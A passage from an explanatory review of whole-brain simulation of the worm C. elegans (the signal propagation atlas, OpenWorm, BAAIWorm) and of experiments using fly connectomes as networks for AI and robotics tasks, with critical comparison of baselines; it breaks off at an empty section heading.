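For decades the only direct way to measure a neuron's electrical properties was to attach an electrode to it. According to an estimate in Asterisk, an experimenter can do this for about three neurons at once, far too few to show how the whole network behaves.

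In 2011 David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a project called Nemaload to get round this. He planned to use optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light, to disturb a living worm's nervous system many thousands of times and record the effects. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm was still an open problem in 2020. Nemaload ended in 2012 according to Asterisk, or in October 2013 according to OpenWorm, the volunteer project to simulate the worm. His forecast failed partly because brighter calcium indicators (proteins that glow when a neuron is active) and microscopes fast enough to follow a whole worm brain became widely available only in the years after he stopped.

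### Measuring how signals travel

Twelve years after Dalrymple's forecast, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment much like the one he had wanted. The researchers held 113 worms still, activated one neuron with light every 30 seconds, and watched for calcium changes in the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. The atlas records the total effect of one neuron on another, whether the signal travelled directly or through other cells.

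Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a functional connection. This is a lower limit, because many more pairs responded on only some trials, and the test could not classify them either way. Directly wired pairs were more likely to respond than distant ones, as expected from the map, but a large fraction of them reliably showed no response.

Randi and colleagues simulated the network with connection strengths from the connectome, signs from gene activity and common assumptions about timing. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but R² across all pairs was below zero, which means the predicted sizes fit worse than assigning every pair the average response. The researchers then adjusted the strengths and signs to fit their measurements, without adding any links missing from the connectome. The fit improved but remained poor.

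The 2024 fly model's 91% accuracy looks much better than these results, but it was measured on simple questions, mostly about two well-studied circuits. Randi and colleagues wanted to know the size of the response between almost any two neurons in the head. A map can be good enough to show where a strong signal will probably go without being good enough to simulate the whole animal.

Some of the missing information concerns neuropeptides and other substances that neurons can release, which drift through the surrounding fluid to cells those neurons don't touch. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release many of these substances. The simulation matched the mutants better than it matched ordinary worms, though still not well.

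A modeller who relies only on the wiring map would miss signals from the neuron RID. It has few outgoing synapses, and the map shows no strong route from it to the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest routes depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. When Randi and colleagues activated RID, all three cell types responded strongly, but in the mutants they responded weakly or not at all. All three also have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

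A wider search found 53 neuron pairs that communicated in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. Their signals travelled about as fast as those between other pairs, some in less than a second. Some peptides therefore carry signals as quickly as synapses do, so a modeller can't treat peptides only as a slow influence on how the wired network behaves.

The atlas has limits as a description of a healthy worm. The genetic changes that made the experiment possible also slowed the worms to an average of 0.02 mm a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The experimenters activated one neuron at a time, so they couldn't see how signals combine. The assumptions in their simulation could explain some of its errors, but not why so many directly wired pairs failed to respond.

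In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) found that the map and the atlas mostly disagree even in their broad organisation. The Transmitter reports that across most of the brain, groups of neurons that are closely wired together don't match the groups that respond alike. According to the abstract of the talk *How a neural network's signaling relates to its structure*, the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, is an exception because its neurons form a distinct group in both networks. Each network also has a set of hubs that connect strongly to one another, but the 2025 journal version reports that the two sets share only one pair of neurons, AVEL and AVER.

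### Fitting the wired network to the measurements

The preprint *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* makes the wiring look much more informative. It describes a simple model fitted to recordings from worms whose neurons had been activated with light. Models of this type update the activity of the whole network by a rule of the form

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

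Here x(t) is the activity of the neurons at step t, u(t) is the stimulation, and B sets how strongly the stimulation acts on each neuron. The entries of A are the connection strengths, which can be non-zero only where the connectome has a synapse. Their sizes and signs come from the recordings.

If neuron J connects to neuron K with a strength of 0.5, and K connects to neuron L with a strength of 0.4, then one unit of activity in J adds 0.5 to K at the next step and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to L at the step after that. The model can therefore account for responses between neurons that the map doesn't join directly, such as J and L.

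The researchers tested the fitted model on worms they had left out of the fitting. It captured the responses of individual neurons 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allows. Responses vary a good deal between trials and between worms, so this doesn't mean the model explained 92% of what the neurons did. Models with equally sparse but shuffled wiring did much worse, so the worm's own pattern of connections clearly helped.

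Adding connections that are absent from the map did not improve the predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the 53 pairs that seem to communicate by chemicals alone. Perhaps the fitted strengths already account for some of the chemical signalling. If J affects L through a peptide, the fitting procedure can strengthen a wired route from J to L and predict L's response correctly, even though the signal did not take that route. The predictions would still be useful, but the strengths in A would not match those of real synapses, and the model might make wrong predictions if someone removed a neuron on that route.

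An earlier paper, *Connectome-constrained Latent Variable Model of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, also found the worm's wiring useful. It fitted a simulation of the nervous system to calcium recordings, and the simulation predicted the activity of withheld neurons significantly better with the connectome than without it. Together, these models suggest that the connectome was useful all along but needed to be combined with measurements from living worms. They don't amount to a simulated worm, since predicting how neurons respond in an immobilised animal is much easier than reproducing how a worm behaves. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

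### OpenWorm

Long before the atlas existed, several groups tried to simulate a moving worm directly from the map. In the late 1990s, teams in Oregon and Tokyo planned complete models but published only parts of them. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University made a virtual worm back away when poked on the head. They didn't know the strengths of its connections, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to choose values that produced the right reaction.

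OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate all 302 of the worm's neurons, which the software engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. He and Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student, started the project with other volunteers a year later. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) described the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology, which ruled out simply training a network to crawl. The project raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014 and published a group of papers on its main components in 2018.

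The body is the most developed part. The program Sibernetic represents the worm and the liquid or gel around it as about 100,000 particles. At each step, it estimates the density and pressure around every particle from the positions of its neighbours, calculates the forces between them, and moves them. This method, smoothed particle hydrodynamics, lets a soft body bend and push against fluid without a fixed grid. Each of the worm's 95 body-wall muscles pulls harder as its simulated calcium level rises.

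A second program, c302, builds the nervous system from the connectome. In its February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) describes the working version as 302 identical neurons with graded synapses. Their ion channels, the pores that let current through a cell's membrane, come from a model of worm muscle. All synapses have the same baseline strength. The connectome therefore determines which neurons connect, but a neuron that senses salt has the same electrical properties as one that drives a muscle.

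Signals in this simulation pass from the neurons to the muscles and from the muscles to the body, but no signals return from the body to the neurons. The virtual worm can't feel a touch, smell food or sense its own posture. It also has no working pharynx, gut or egg-laying system.

OpenWorm reports that runs of 15 milliseconds produce movement, with speed, curvature and wave frequency within 15% of a real worm's. But a crawling worm takes roughly two seconds to pass one wave along its body, so such a run covers less than 1% of a wave. The project also lists its automatic movement-checking software as broken, and its video software runs out of memory on simulations longer than two seconds. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence that the simulated neurons make the worm crawl as a real one does.

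The roadmap sets out how the project hopes to fill the gaps:

| Target date | Planned result |
|---|---|
| Mid-June 2026 | Software that anyone can run, with automatic tests against real worms |
| September 2026 | 128 distinct classes of neuron instead of one |
| December 2026 | Senses, including touch, and 31,479 interactions between peptides and receptors |
| June 2027 | Pharynx, intestine and egg-laying system |
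| No fixed date | All 959 cells of the adult body, viewable in a web browser |

These dates looked optimistic from the start. The later modelling depends on the June software, which the roadmap lists as "Proposed", and most of the work on that software still needs leaders. The project plans to test its simulation against Randi and colleagues' atlas, and requires a correlation above 0.5 between the simulated and measured connections before it adds more biology. Its example of progress is a rise from 0.3 to 0.36, which is still below that threshold.

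According to a 2025 Asterisk article, OpenWorm had made no substantial progress in ten years towards a truly scientific simulation of the whole brain because it lacked data. That explanation was fair in 2015 but has become less convincing since 2023, because the project now has the atlas, better data on gene activity and a list of likely peptide signals. It lacks people to build them into the model and check the result.

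### BAAIWorm

Zhao and colleagues, a team led by Lei Ma in Beijing, published a more detailed simulation, BAAIWorm, in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. It joins a nervous system, a body and an environment so that each affects the next. Its detailed network has 136 neurons, although the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes BAAIWorm as a model of the entire 302-neuron system. OpenWorm's roadmap treats fitting all 302 neurons as an extension of the team's method.

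The modellers divided each neuron's cell body and branches into many small compartments. Each compartment has its own voltage and exchanges current with its neighbours, so an input near the tip of a branch can fade before it reaches the rest of the cell. This can't happen in OpenWorm's current neurons or in the point neurons of the 2024 fly model. The modellers then linked the neurons with chemical synapses and with gap junctions, which are electrical connections that fly maps lack. They placed both kinds of connection on the branches.

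Next they had to choose the connection strengths. They ran the network and compared the correlations between its neurons' activity with those in recordings of real worms. They then adjusted the strengths by gradient descent to bring the two sets of correlations closer, and repeated the process. Lappalainen and colleagues used the same general method on their fly model.

Correlations are a weak guide to how neurons affect one another. If C excites both A and B, then A and B will be active together even if neither has any effect on the other. A fit could reproduce their correlation with a strong connection from A to B or from B to A, or with a shared input from C. The map rules out some of these but often leaves several. Randi and colleagues activated neurons one by one for this reason, and their atlas would be a harder test for BAAIWorm than the correlations used to fit it.

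BAAIWorm's body consists of 3,341 tetrahedrons, small four-sided blocks that can stretch and squash, and has 96 muscles in four rows of 24. A real worm has 95, and the modellers added one for symmetry. BAAIWorm calculates only thrust and drag on the surface of the body, which takes much less computing than simulating the water itself, as Sibernetic does.

| Part of BAAIWorm | Where it comes from |
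|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | Measured, from the connectome |
| Neurons' electrical behaviour | Modelled on measurements from real neurons |
| Connection weights and synaptic delays | Fitted to recordings |
| Arrangement of muscles | Anatomy, with one muscle added |
| Forces from the water | Simplified physics |
| Sense of food | Simplified input based on the local concentration |

The modellers placed the body in a virtual space where food concentration rises towards one point. The concentration at the worm's position stimulates its sensory neurons, activity spreads through the network, and the network's output makes the muscles contract. The body moves, which changes the concentration the worm senses next. Zhao and colleagues report that the simulated worm zigzags towards the food as real worms do.

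How much of this behaviour comes from the wiring depends heavily on the step between neurons and muscles. If a modeller copies the connections from each motor neuron to its muscles, the network has to produce the rhythm of crawling itself. If the modeller instead fits a conversion that turns whatever the motor neurons are doing into a crawling pattern, much of the crawling may come from the conversion, as the virtual fly's leg movements came from its trained controllers. The National Biomedical Imaging Center describes the step only in general terms, as neural computation that drives muscle contraction.

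The team also altered connections in the network and reports that this disrupted both the neural control of movement and the movement itself. So the network affects how the body moves, but damaging almost any network that controls a body would have some effect. It would be more convincing if removing a particular neuron or type of connection caused the same fault in the simulation as in a living worm.

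In *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*, a small group describes its independent attempt to reproduce BAAIWorm, which began in July 2025. They chose BAAIWorm because it seemed to be the most biologically faithful emulation attempt published so far. Getting the code to run took several weeks and a virtual machine that copied the original setup. They then measured the worm's distance from the food and found a "consistent divergence" from the behaviour they expected. They suspected that the food gradient calculation was the cause, and in late August they discussed the results with one of the original authors.

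The central claim for the closed-loop model is that the virtual worm moves towards food, and the one detailed attempt to reproduce this did not confirm it. That doesn't refute the claim, since the group's write-up is unfinished and the fault could lie in their setup or in the conditions they tested. Padraig Gleeson, who has worked on OpenWorm for years, praised BAAIWorm for bringing so much information on the worm's physiology and anatomy into one model. That is safer than the claim about zigzagging towards food, because it doesn't depend on how well the virtual worm finds its food.

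### What biologists and engineers have gained

Most of the new biology came from experiments on living worms. The simulations helped mainly by showing what the wiring could not explain. The best example is the discovery that peptides can carry fast signals between neurons that share no synapse. Randi and colleagues could recognise many of these signals as unexpected only because they could compare them with predictions from the wiring map. They also found that activating the neuron AVJ excites AVD, which is involved in backward movement, although earlier work had linked AVJ to forward movement.

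Simulations have also produced some hypotheses. The dissertation *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes a model with the complete connectome, muscles, a body and a sense of posture. Stimulating neurons known to be involved in forward or backward movement makes the virtual worm move in the corresponding direction. The model's developer also removed neurons in the simulation to infer which circuits might be involved in the response to touch. Someone would have to test these predictions on worms, as Shiu and colleagues tested theirs on flies.

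*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* focuses on the neurons that switch the worm between moving forward and reversing. Without any input, the model's forward neurons settle at higher activity than its reversal neurons, so the network is biased towards moving forward, which matches earlier findings. The circuit thus has a default action that an input can override, an idea robot designers could easily reach without studying worms.

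OpenWorm's founders and later modellers have hoped that their work would help AI, but the results so far fall well short of that hope. The project's 2018 overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, justifies including a body partly by citing AI researchers' idea that feedback between sensing and movement might help AI systems learn from less data. The 2026 review *From small brains to smart machines* suggests that a model of the worm's brain, body and environment could serve as a reference for small, robust networks that steer robots. It sums up the useful part as "compact neural circuits + closed-loop interaction", but engineers used feedback control long before anyone simulated worms, and compactness is a goal for a network rather than a computation it performs.

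*Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a legged robot connected to a simulation of the worm's nervous system. Since a worm has no legs, the robot's builders had to design the link between the network and the robot's movements. As with the virtual fly controlled by a worm's connectome, good movement alone is little evidence that the worm's wiring is suited to controlling the body it was given.

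Some AI methods are named after worm circuits, but neither OpenWorm nor BAAIWorm produced them. The strongest result for the worm's wiring is still that the fitted model predicted the activity of a worm's neurons better than versions with shuffled wiring did. That is valuable to neuroscientists, but it doesn't give engineers a new way to control a robot or train a network.

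## Fly wiring used as a network for artificial tasks

A wiring map could be useful to engineers even if nobody understands it, as long as a network with the fly's connections does some task better than one without them. Since 2025, several groups have tested this with images, chess, walking, arithmetic, simple sentences and robot navigation. These tests are the most direct evidence on whether copying a brain helps AI, though much depends on the baseline each fly network was compared with.

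### A larva's brain as a fixed network

Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Biological Processing Units*, used the connectome of a fly larva about six hours old, which has roughly 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, took its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter, and never changed either. The network updates itself by

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + E(t))

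Here x lists the activity of every neuron, W holds the fixed connections, E is the input, and f sets negative values to zero. The input reaches only the 430 sensory neurons, and the answer comes from 218 output neurons. Training adjusts the step that converts a picture into input and the step that converts output activity into an answer. This is reservoir computing, except that the input step is trained too.

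The larval network identified 98% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test and 58% of the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of object. Yu and colleagues compared it with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network in which each layer feeds the next, but froze the MLP's middle connections at random values. This MLP scored 97% and 52%, which shows that the larva's wiring makes a better frozen layer than one kind of random wiring. Fully trained image networks have for years exceeded 99% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

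Yu and colleagues didn't test a rewired version of the larva's network, so the advantage could come from having loops or a few heavily connected neurons. In a related preprint, *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026), Cho and colleagues compared reservoirs wired like parts of the adult fly's brain with equally sparse random ones. They report that the two kinds generally performed about equally well, but the fly reservoirs did better relative to their total connection strength and held up better when neurons were lost.

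Two further experiments on the larval network suggest that it works as a general-purpose mixer of signals rather than as a larva's visual system. In one, Yu and colleagues enlarged the network to as much as five times its original size by generating extra neurons that followed the average connection pattern among sensory, internal and output cells. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose steadily with size, although four-fifths of the neurons in the largest version had no counterpart in any larva. In the other, they fed the pictures in through the neurons for one sense at a time. When training pictures were scarce, using 26 neurons associated with breathing gave better results than using 29 associated with sight. They point out that the larva's visual circuits may have been immature, but in that case those circuits can't have contributed much to the network's performance.

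### Chess and the tenfold claim

WIRED has reported that a network based on a fly's brain is ten times more efficient than a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The figure appears to come from the chess experiments in *Biological Processing Units*, which measured something other than computing power. A tenfold saving in computing power would matter a great deal to Flourish, which wants AI that runs on a tiny fraction of what is used today, according to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

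Yu and colleagues trained a version of the larval network on 10,000 chess games and tested it on puzzles. It solved about 60%, which they describe as nearly ten times better than a transformer of any size. They compared accuracy after very little training and did not measure energy or computing time, so the result can't show that the network uses less of either. Needing fewer examples is still valuable, but training on a hundred times more games raised the score only from 59% to 63%, and with more data the larger transformers became competitive.

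The larval wiring may not explain even the ability to learn from few games. Before a chess position reached the larval network, a trained encoder turned it into a graph with a link for every potential move by either side. Each link was labeled with features such as whether the move was legal or captured a piece. The graph therefore supplied much chess information that a transformer reading the position as a string of characters would have to learn. Researchers could test what the larval network added by keeping the encoder and either replacing the larval network with a rewired one or removing it, but Yu and colleagues report neither test.

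A different version, with about two million parameters, beat a transformer of the same size. With an added search that looked six moves ahead, it scored 91.7%, higher than a transformer with nine million parameters. But that larger transformer had no search, and looking ahead is a very old way to make a chess program stronger.

### A controller for a walking fly

Walking is a fairer test because flies do it. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, turned the adult FlyWire connectome into a controller called FlyGM for Janelia's virtual fly body. Each neuron holds 32 numbers rather than a single voltage. At each step of the simulation, a trained encoder compresses 1,253 sensor readings into 32 numbers and passes them to the sensory neurons. The network then runs four rounds of message passing. In each round,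 a neuron v collects the sum

M(v) = Σ W(v,u) H(u)

where H(u) is the state of a neuron u that connects to it, and W(v,u) is the number of excitatory synapses from u to v minus the number of inhibitory ones. Suppose v has ten synapses from an excitatory partner and four from an inhibitory one. If one of the 32 numbers is 0.3 in the excitatory partner and 0.5 in the inhibitory one, v receives 10 × 0.3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 for that number. Its new state is then

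H_new(v) = f(M(v), η(v))

The function f is a small trained network that all neurons share, and the descriptor η(v) is a list of trained numbers specific to neuron v. A decoder then turns the states of the brain's output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

FlyGM uses the fly's wiring, but much of the rest of the model doesn't come from the fly. Every sensory neuron gets the same 32-number summary, whether it belongs to an eye or a taste bristle. The decoder has to replace the nerve cord, which FlyWire doesn't include. The model also treats glutamate as excitatory, a choice that made Shiu and colleagues' simulation less accurate.

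FlyGM first learned to walk by imitating a teacher, an ordinary MLP that Janelia had trained on the movements of real flies. It then improved by reinforcement learning, which rewards a controller for the results of its actions. Jin and colleagues trained their comparison networks in the same two stages, so the experiment tests which network learns best from that teacher. The table gives the average error in the fly's heading, in degrees. The last two columns are for turns, with the sharper turn on the right.

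| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turn, 4 rad/s | Turn, 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| FlyGM, all connections equal and no descriptors | 5.00 | 6.59 | 8.52 | 13.23 |
| Degree-preserving rewire | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| MLP | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Random graph | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

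On the hardest turn, FlyGM's error was 8.29 degrees, well below the rewire's 13.55 and the MLP's 13.90. But the comparison with the rewire wasn't quite fair, because FlyGM used signed synapse counts while every connection in the rewire had a strength of one. When FlyGM's connections were also made equal (second row of the table), it still beat the rewire, but by 2.55 degrees instead of 5.26. About half of the advantage must therefore come from which neurons connect to which.

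With its descriptors also removed, FlyGM was only 0.3 degrees better than the rewire on that turn, which is less than the variation between runs. The rewire had kept its descriptors, so the comparison favoured the rewire, but the stripped-down FlyGM still won clearly on straight paths. Jin and colleagues did not report a rewire with synapse counts and signs attached to its shuffled connections. Testing one would show whether the fly's connection strengths in particular help on sharp turns or whether any varied set would do. The doubtful signs make the second possibility a reasonable suspicion.

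The MLP had more adjustable values than FlyGM, but it wasn't the strongest possible comparison. Judging from the description of a companion control, the MLP seems to have compressed its sensor readings into 32 numbers first, as FlyGM does. The teacher had the same four layers of 512 units but not this bottleneck. Jin and colleagues don't list the teacher's heading errors, so one can't tell whether FlyGM matched the ordinary network it learned to walk from.

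Jin and colleagues also compared FlyGM with five standard graph networks, which are AI models designed for data with connections. FlyGM earned an average reward of 334, and the best of the others earned 145. They gave each network the largest size that would fit on one graphics processor. The best competitor had four numbers per neuron and two rounds of message passing, compared with 32 numbers and four rounds for FlyGM, so the difference in size probably explains part of the gap.

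### Addition and simple sentences

Cho and colleagues trained their MaleCNS network on tasks that flies never face. They trained all 25.6 million connections but kept the input encoding and output decoding fixed, so that all the learning took place in the network itself.

The addition task used every pair of whole numbers with a sum of 100 or less. The network trained on 3,584 of these sums and was tested on 792 others. A sum and its reversal, such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38, always went into the same group, so the network couldn't answer a test sum by memorizing its reversal during training. With the fly's wiring, it answered 92.77% of the test sums correctly on average, compared with 67.93% for degree-preserving rewires. Four training runs on the fly's wiring scored 97%, 96%, 99% and 79%, while the best of eight runs on rewires scored 72%.

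The rewired networks' answers were off by only 0.40 on average, counting correct answers as zero, so most of their mistakes must have been small. The fly's wiring helped the network get answers exactly right. The network had 25.6 million connection strengths to adjust for 3,584 examples, or about 7,000 per example, so the task is weak evidence of how efficiently the wiring stores knowledge.

The language task pairs descriptions with sensations in a fly's legs. The network might receive signals for strong pressure on the right middle leg and then weak movement of the right front leg, followed by the question "What did I feel?" It has to describe the events in order, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Cho and colleagues tested it with a scene and its reversal, along with a description of each. They counted an answer as correct only if both matching pairs of scene and description scored higher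 than both mismatched pairs. If the four scores were random, this would happen in 2! × 2! / 4! = 1/6 of cases, or 16.7%.

The fly's wiring averaged 61.59% and the rewires 44.17% across four choices of which neurons receive the words and which produce the answer. The fly's wiring scored higher under every choice. Under the choice the researchers had used while developing the method, it scored 71.35%, and the best of 20 rewires scored 58.85%. Its scores under the other three were between 56% and 61%. Perhaps the settings suited the fly's wiring particularly well under the choice used to develop them.

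The network did use the sensations. When Cho and colleagues gave it the sensations from a different scene, its accuracy fell from 60.94% to 19.27%, close to chance. But it learned some features much better than others. It matched both scenes in a pair to the right descriptions in 59% of cases when the scenes differed only in how long a signal lasted, but in only 4% when they differed only in the signal's speed.

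They also trained a fully connected network with about the same number of adjustable strengths, which scored 8.72%, worse than guessing. It had only 5,058 units and used the same training settings as the much larger, sparser fly network. A well-designed conventional network would surely beat chance on a task with 100 words and a fixed grammar, so this one is a poor guide to how the fly network compares with ordinary AI. The fly network's win over it is much weaker evidence than its win over the rewired networks.

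### Could two-way connections explain the gain?

Rewiring cuts the share of two-way connections from 29.89% to about 0.5%. Two-way connections could help a network retain information, because two neurons that excite each other can stay active after the input ends. The language network needs to retain a scene while it processes the question, but the addition network has no such need because it receives the numbers again at each of its 64 updates. Two-way connections could still help the addition network by letting neurons adjust to one another from one update to the next, but Cho and colleagues didn't test this.

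Rewiring also shortens the average route from the leg sensors to the output neurons from 2.55 connections to 1.38. But this is unlikely to explain the gain on the addition task, because the researchers fed the numbers into randomly chosen neurons rather than into the fly's senses. In the language task, the routes from the words to the output were equally long in both kinds of network. Two-way connections therefore remain a plausible explanation for the gain on the language task and a possible one for the gain on the addition task. Rewiring also breaks up the fly's communities of neurons, which could matter for both tasks.

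The fully connected network failed even though all its connections are two-way, which is slight evidence against the idea that two-way connections help. It shows that they alone don't guarantee success. They might still explain the difference between the fly network and its rewired versions, which have the same size and sparsity as the original.

One could test this by shuffling two-way connections only with each other, and one-way connections only with each other. If A and B connect both ways, and so do C and D, a swap would connect A with D and C with B, both ways. The shuffled network would keep the fly's 29.89% but lose nearly everything else about who connects to whom. Cho and colleagues recommend controls of this kind but haven't run them.

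The result would matter a great deal for spillover. If the new rewires performed as well as the fly wiring, engineers could apply the principle without a connectome by making about 30% of a sparse network's connections two-way. They could then try other percentages and other tasks. If the new rewires did no better than the old ones, two-way connections alone would not explain the fly wiring's advantage, and any principle behind it would still be unknown.

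### A visual task on which random wiring wins

Random wiring did better than the fly's on one set of tasks. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* describes a model that sends pictures through a realistic fly eye into the FlyWire connectome. Activity passes from neuron to neuron three times, and a simple readout makes a decision from the average activity of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. Training can weaken a connection or reverse its sign but can't strengthen it beyond the limit set by its synapse count.

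After training, all versions of the network distinguished blue from yellow almost perfectly, and the version with the fly's wiring was 92% accurate even before training. The fly version also learned to identify which of two colours had more dots. It was right 64% of the time when one colour had one and a half times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many. It scored 64% at distinguishing circles from stars. A version in which each neuron's outgoing connections went to random new targets scored 70%, and it also did better than the fly's wiring at comparing dots.

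The random network had an advantage because its new connections often ran across the brain, so its signals reached nearly every neuron within two steps. A real fly would have to grow and power that extra wiring. When the researchers shuffled synapses only between pairs of neurons about equally far apart, the fly's wiring performed slightly better than the shuffled version. They conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the resources it uses.

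However, when the researchers removed connections from the random network until its total wiring length matched the fly's, it still beat the fly network. So the fly network wins only against networks that also match the lengths of its individual connections, and the researchers compared only one network of each kind. Short wiring also matters little in software, where a connection between distant neurons takes no more computing power than one between neighbours. It could matter to chip designers, because long wires on a chip take up space and use energy.

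These results also fit the idea that two-way connections help with memory. Giving connections random targets must have destroyed most of the fly's two-way pairs, yet accuracy went up on a task that required no memory and gave signals only three steps to get from the eye to the Kenyon cells. The tasks and the shuffling differ in too many other ways for the results to confirm the idea.

### Navigation with damaged sensors

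In robotics, a fly network has come closest to beating a modern alternative that uses similar resources. In *FLYNN*, Wang and Chen (2026) presented a network based on fly-brain wiring that steers a simulated robot. They argued that ordinary networks fail too easily in new surroundings or when they lose a sense. Their network receives the camera image through the fly's photoreceptors, contact with obstacles through touch bristles, and the goal's direction through neurons in the antennae. Descending neurons control the robot's speed and heading.

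Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, retrained this network and added a laser scanner. They fed the scanner's distance readings into 37 neurons that normally sense vibration in the bristles on a fly's head. During training, the network drove the robot while a conventional route planner supplied the command it should have given at each moment. They compared it with networks including MobileNet and EfficientNet, which are compact image networks, each with an added memory component, and a "small-world" network, in which most connections are local and a few are long. The first four columns give the percentage of runs in which the robot reached its goal with the scanner on.

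| Network | Both cameras | Left camera off | No cameras | Unfamiliar textures | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 96.6 | 73.4 | 64.6 | 58.4 | 3.9 million |
| MobileNet | 86.6 | 85.4 | 56.6 | 0 | 11.6 million |
| EfficientNet | 85.2 | 59.2 | 44.6 | 0 | 18.1 million |
| Small-world | 88.8 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 7.4 | 5.6 million |

The fly network performed best in most conditions, although it had received less training than any of the models it was compared with. It had about as many adjustable values as MobileNet and needed roughly a third as many operations. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi describe this saving as "not an orders-of-magnitude advantage". They counted multiplications and didn't measure the energy a real device would use. Fetching values from memory also takes energy, which they say could change the comparison in either direction.

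They trained each network only once, however, and results can shift with retraining. When they retrained the original FLYNN, it reached the goal in 53% of runs without cameras and 29% with unfamiliar textures, compared with published figures of about 44% and 42%. Differences in the training and tests may explain part of that gap, but differences of about ten points between networks in the table should still be treated with caution.

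The zeros for MobileNet and EfficientNet are harder to attribute to chance. Both networks were trained only in a checkerboard arena, and they did worse with an unfamiliar picture than with no picture. Engineers usually address this by training on many textures. A fairer test would train every network that way and then check whether the fly wiring still had an advantage. The small-world network is also a weaker control than a degree-preserving rewire.

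### A single number from the fly

*FlyCNS* (Zhang, Lin and Lu, 2026) uses one ratio from the BANC connectome, rather than copying every connection, to train a simulated four-legged robot. Each leg has its own controller, which exchanges messages with a central coordinator. When communication is limited, the robot has to learn which messages are worth sending. The training nudges it towards the fly's balance between signals that go up to the brain and signals that come down.

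To find that balance, they summarised the fly's upward and downward connections in two tables and calculated how many independent patterns each contains. Their measure, called effective rank, is

r = exp(−Σ q(j) log q(j))

where q(j) is the share of the table accounted for by pattern j. Three equally important patterns give r = 3, and a single pattern gives r = 1. The upward table's share of the two ranks combined was 0.554, so the training gently penalised the robot if it didn't send about 55% of its messages upwards.

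FlyCNS performed well even with little communication. With about 22% of the full traffic, it scored 0.882 for following commands, compared with 0.934 for a robot that sent everything. Two alternatives without the fly's ratio of upward to downward traffic scored 0.436 and 0.547 while sending slightly more. But Zhang and colleagues did not test FlyCNS with the ratio removed, and their traffic figures suggest that the ratio had very little effect. FlyCNS sent only 42–47% of its traffic upwards, whereas the fly sends more up than down. The alternatives split theirs almost evenly, so they were closer to the fly than FlyCNS was. By the paper's formula, the penalty for departing from the fly's ratio was about 0.0003, too small to influence the results much. The gain probably came from other parts of the design or from its training.

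### Cost and distance from current AI

No study here shows a network with a fly's wiring beating a well-tuned modern architecture that uses the same computing resources. The navigation study comes closest, but its image networks date from 2019 and their training left them unable to handle new textures. FlyGM has fewer adjustable values than the MLP it beat, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it takes longer per step and uses more memory. The difference in computation is probably large. If FlyGM uses only the 2.7 million connections that FlyWire's makers count, four rounds with 32 numbers per neuron require about 350 million multiplications per step, while the MLP needs roughly 0.9 million.

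Most of the tasks are also far from what AI developers work on. Language models write software and answer open-ended questions, so adding numbers up to 100 or ordering two sensations in a 100-word vocabulary wouldn't help them. Nobody has shown that the advantage over rewired networks persists in larger tasks, and in at least one other study stricter controls removed most of it. Robotics engineers, however, do want small controllers that keep working when a camera fails. Two independent researchers took up FLYNN within months of its release, which is a modest sign of outside interest.

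An engineer who wants an efficient robot may not need to copy an insect's wiring. *An Efficient Insect-inspired Approach for Visual Point-goal Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that finds its way to a target using simplified models of two insect brain structures, one involved in learning associations and the other in tracking position. It reportedly performs about as well as recent leading systems while using many orders of magnitude less computation. This saving is far larger than any shown with a copied connectome, and it comes from ideas about what insect circuits do rather than from a copy of their connections.

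## Whether the wiring or the training does the work

Networks with the fly's wiring have beaten rewired ones at walking, addition and describing sensations, but much of those networks' behaviour came from training. A powerful enough training method might produce similar behaviour with almost any wiring. Brunton, Abe and colleagues made this point in *The digital sphinx* by giving a simulated fly a worm's nervous system.

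### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

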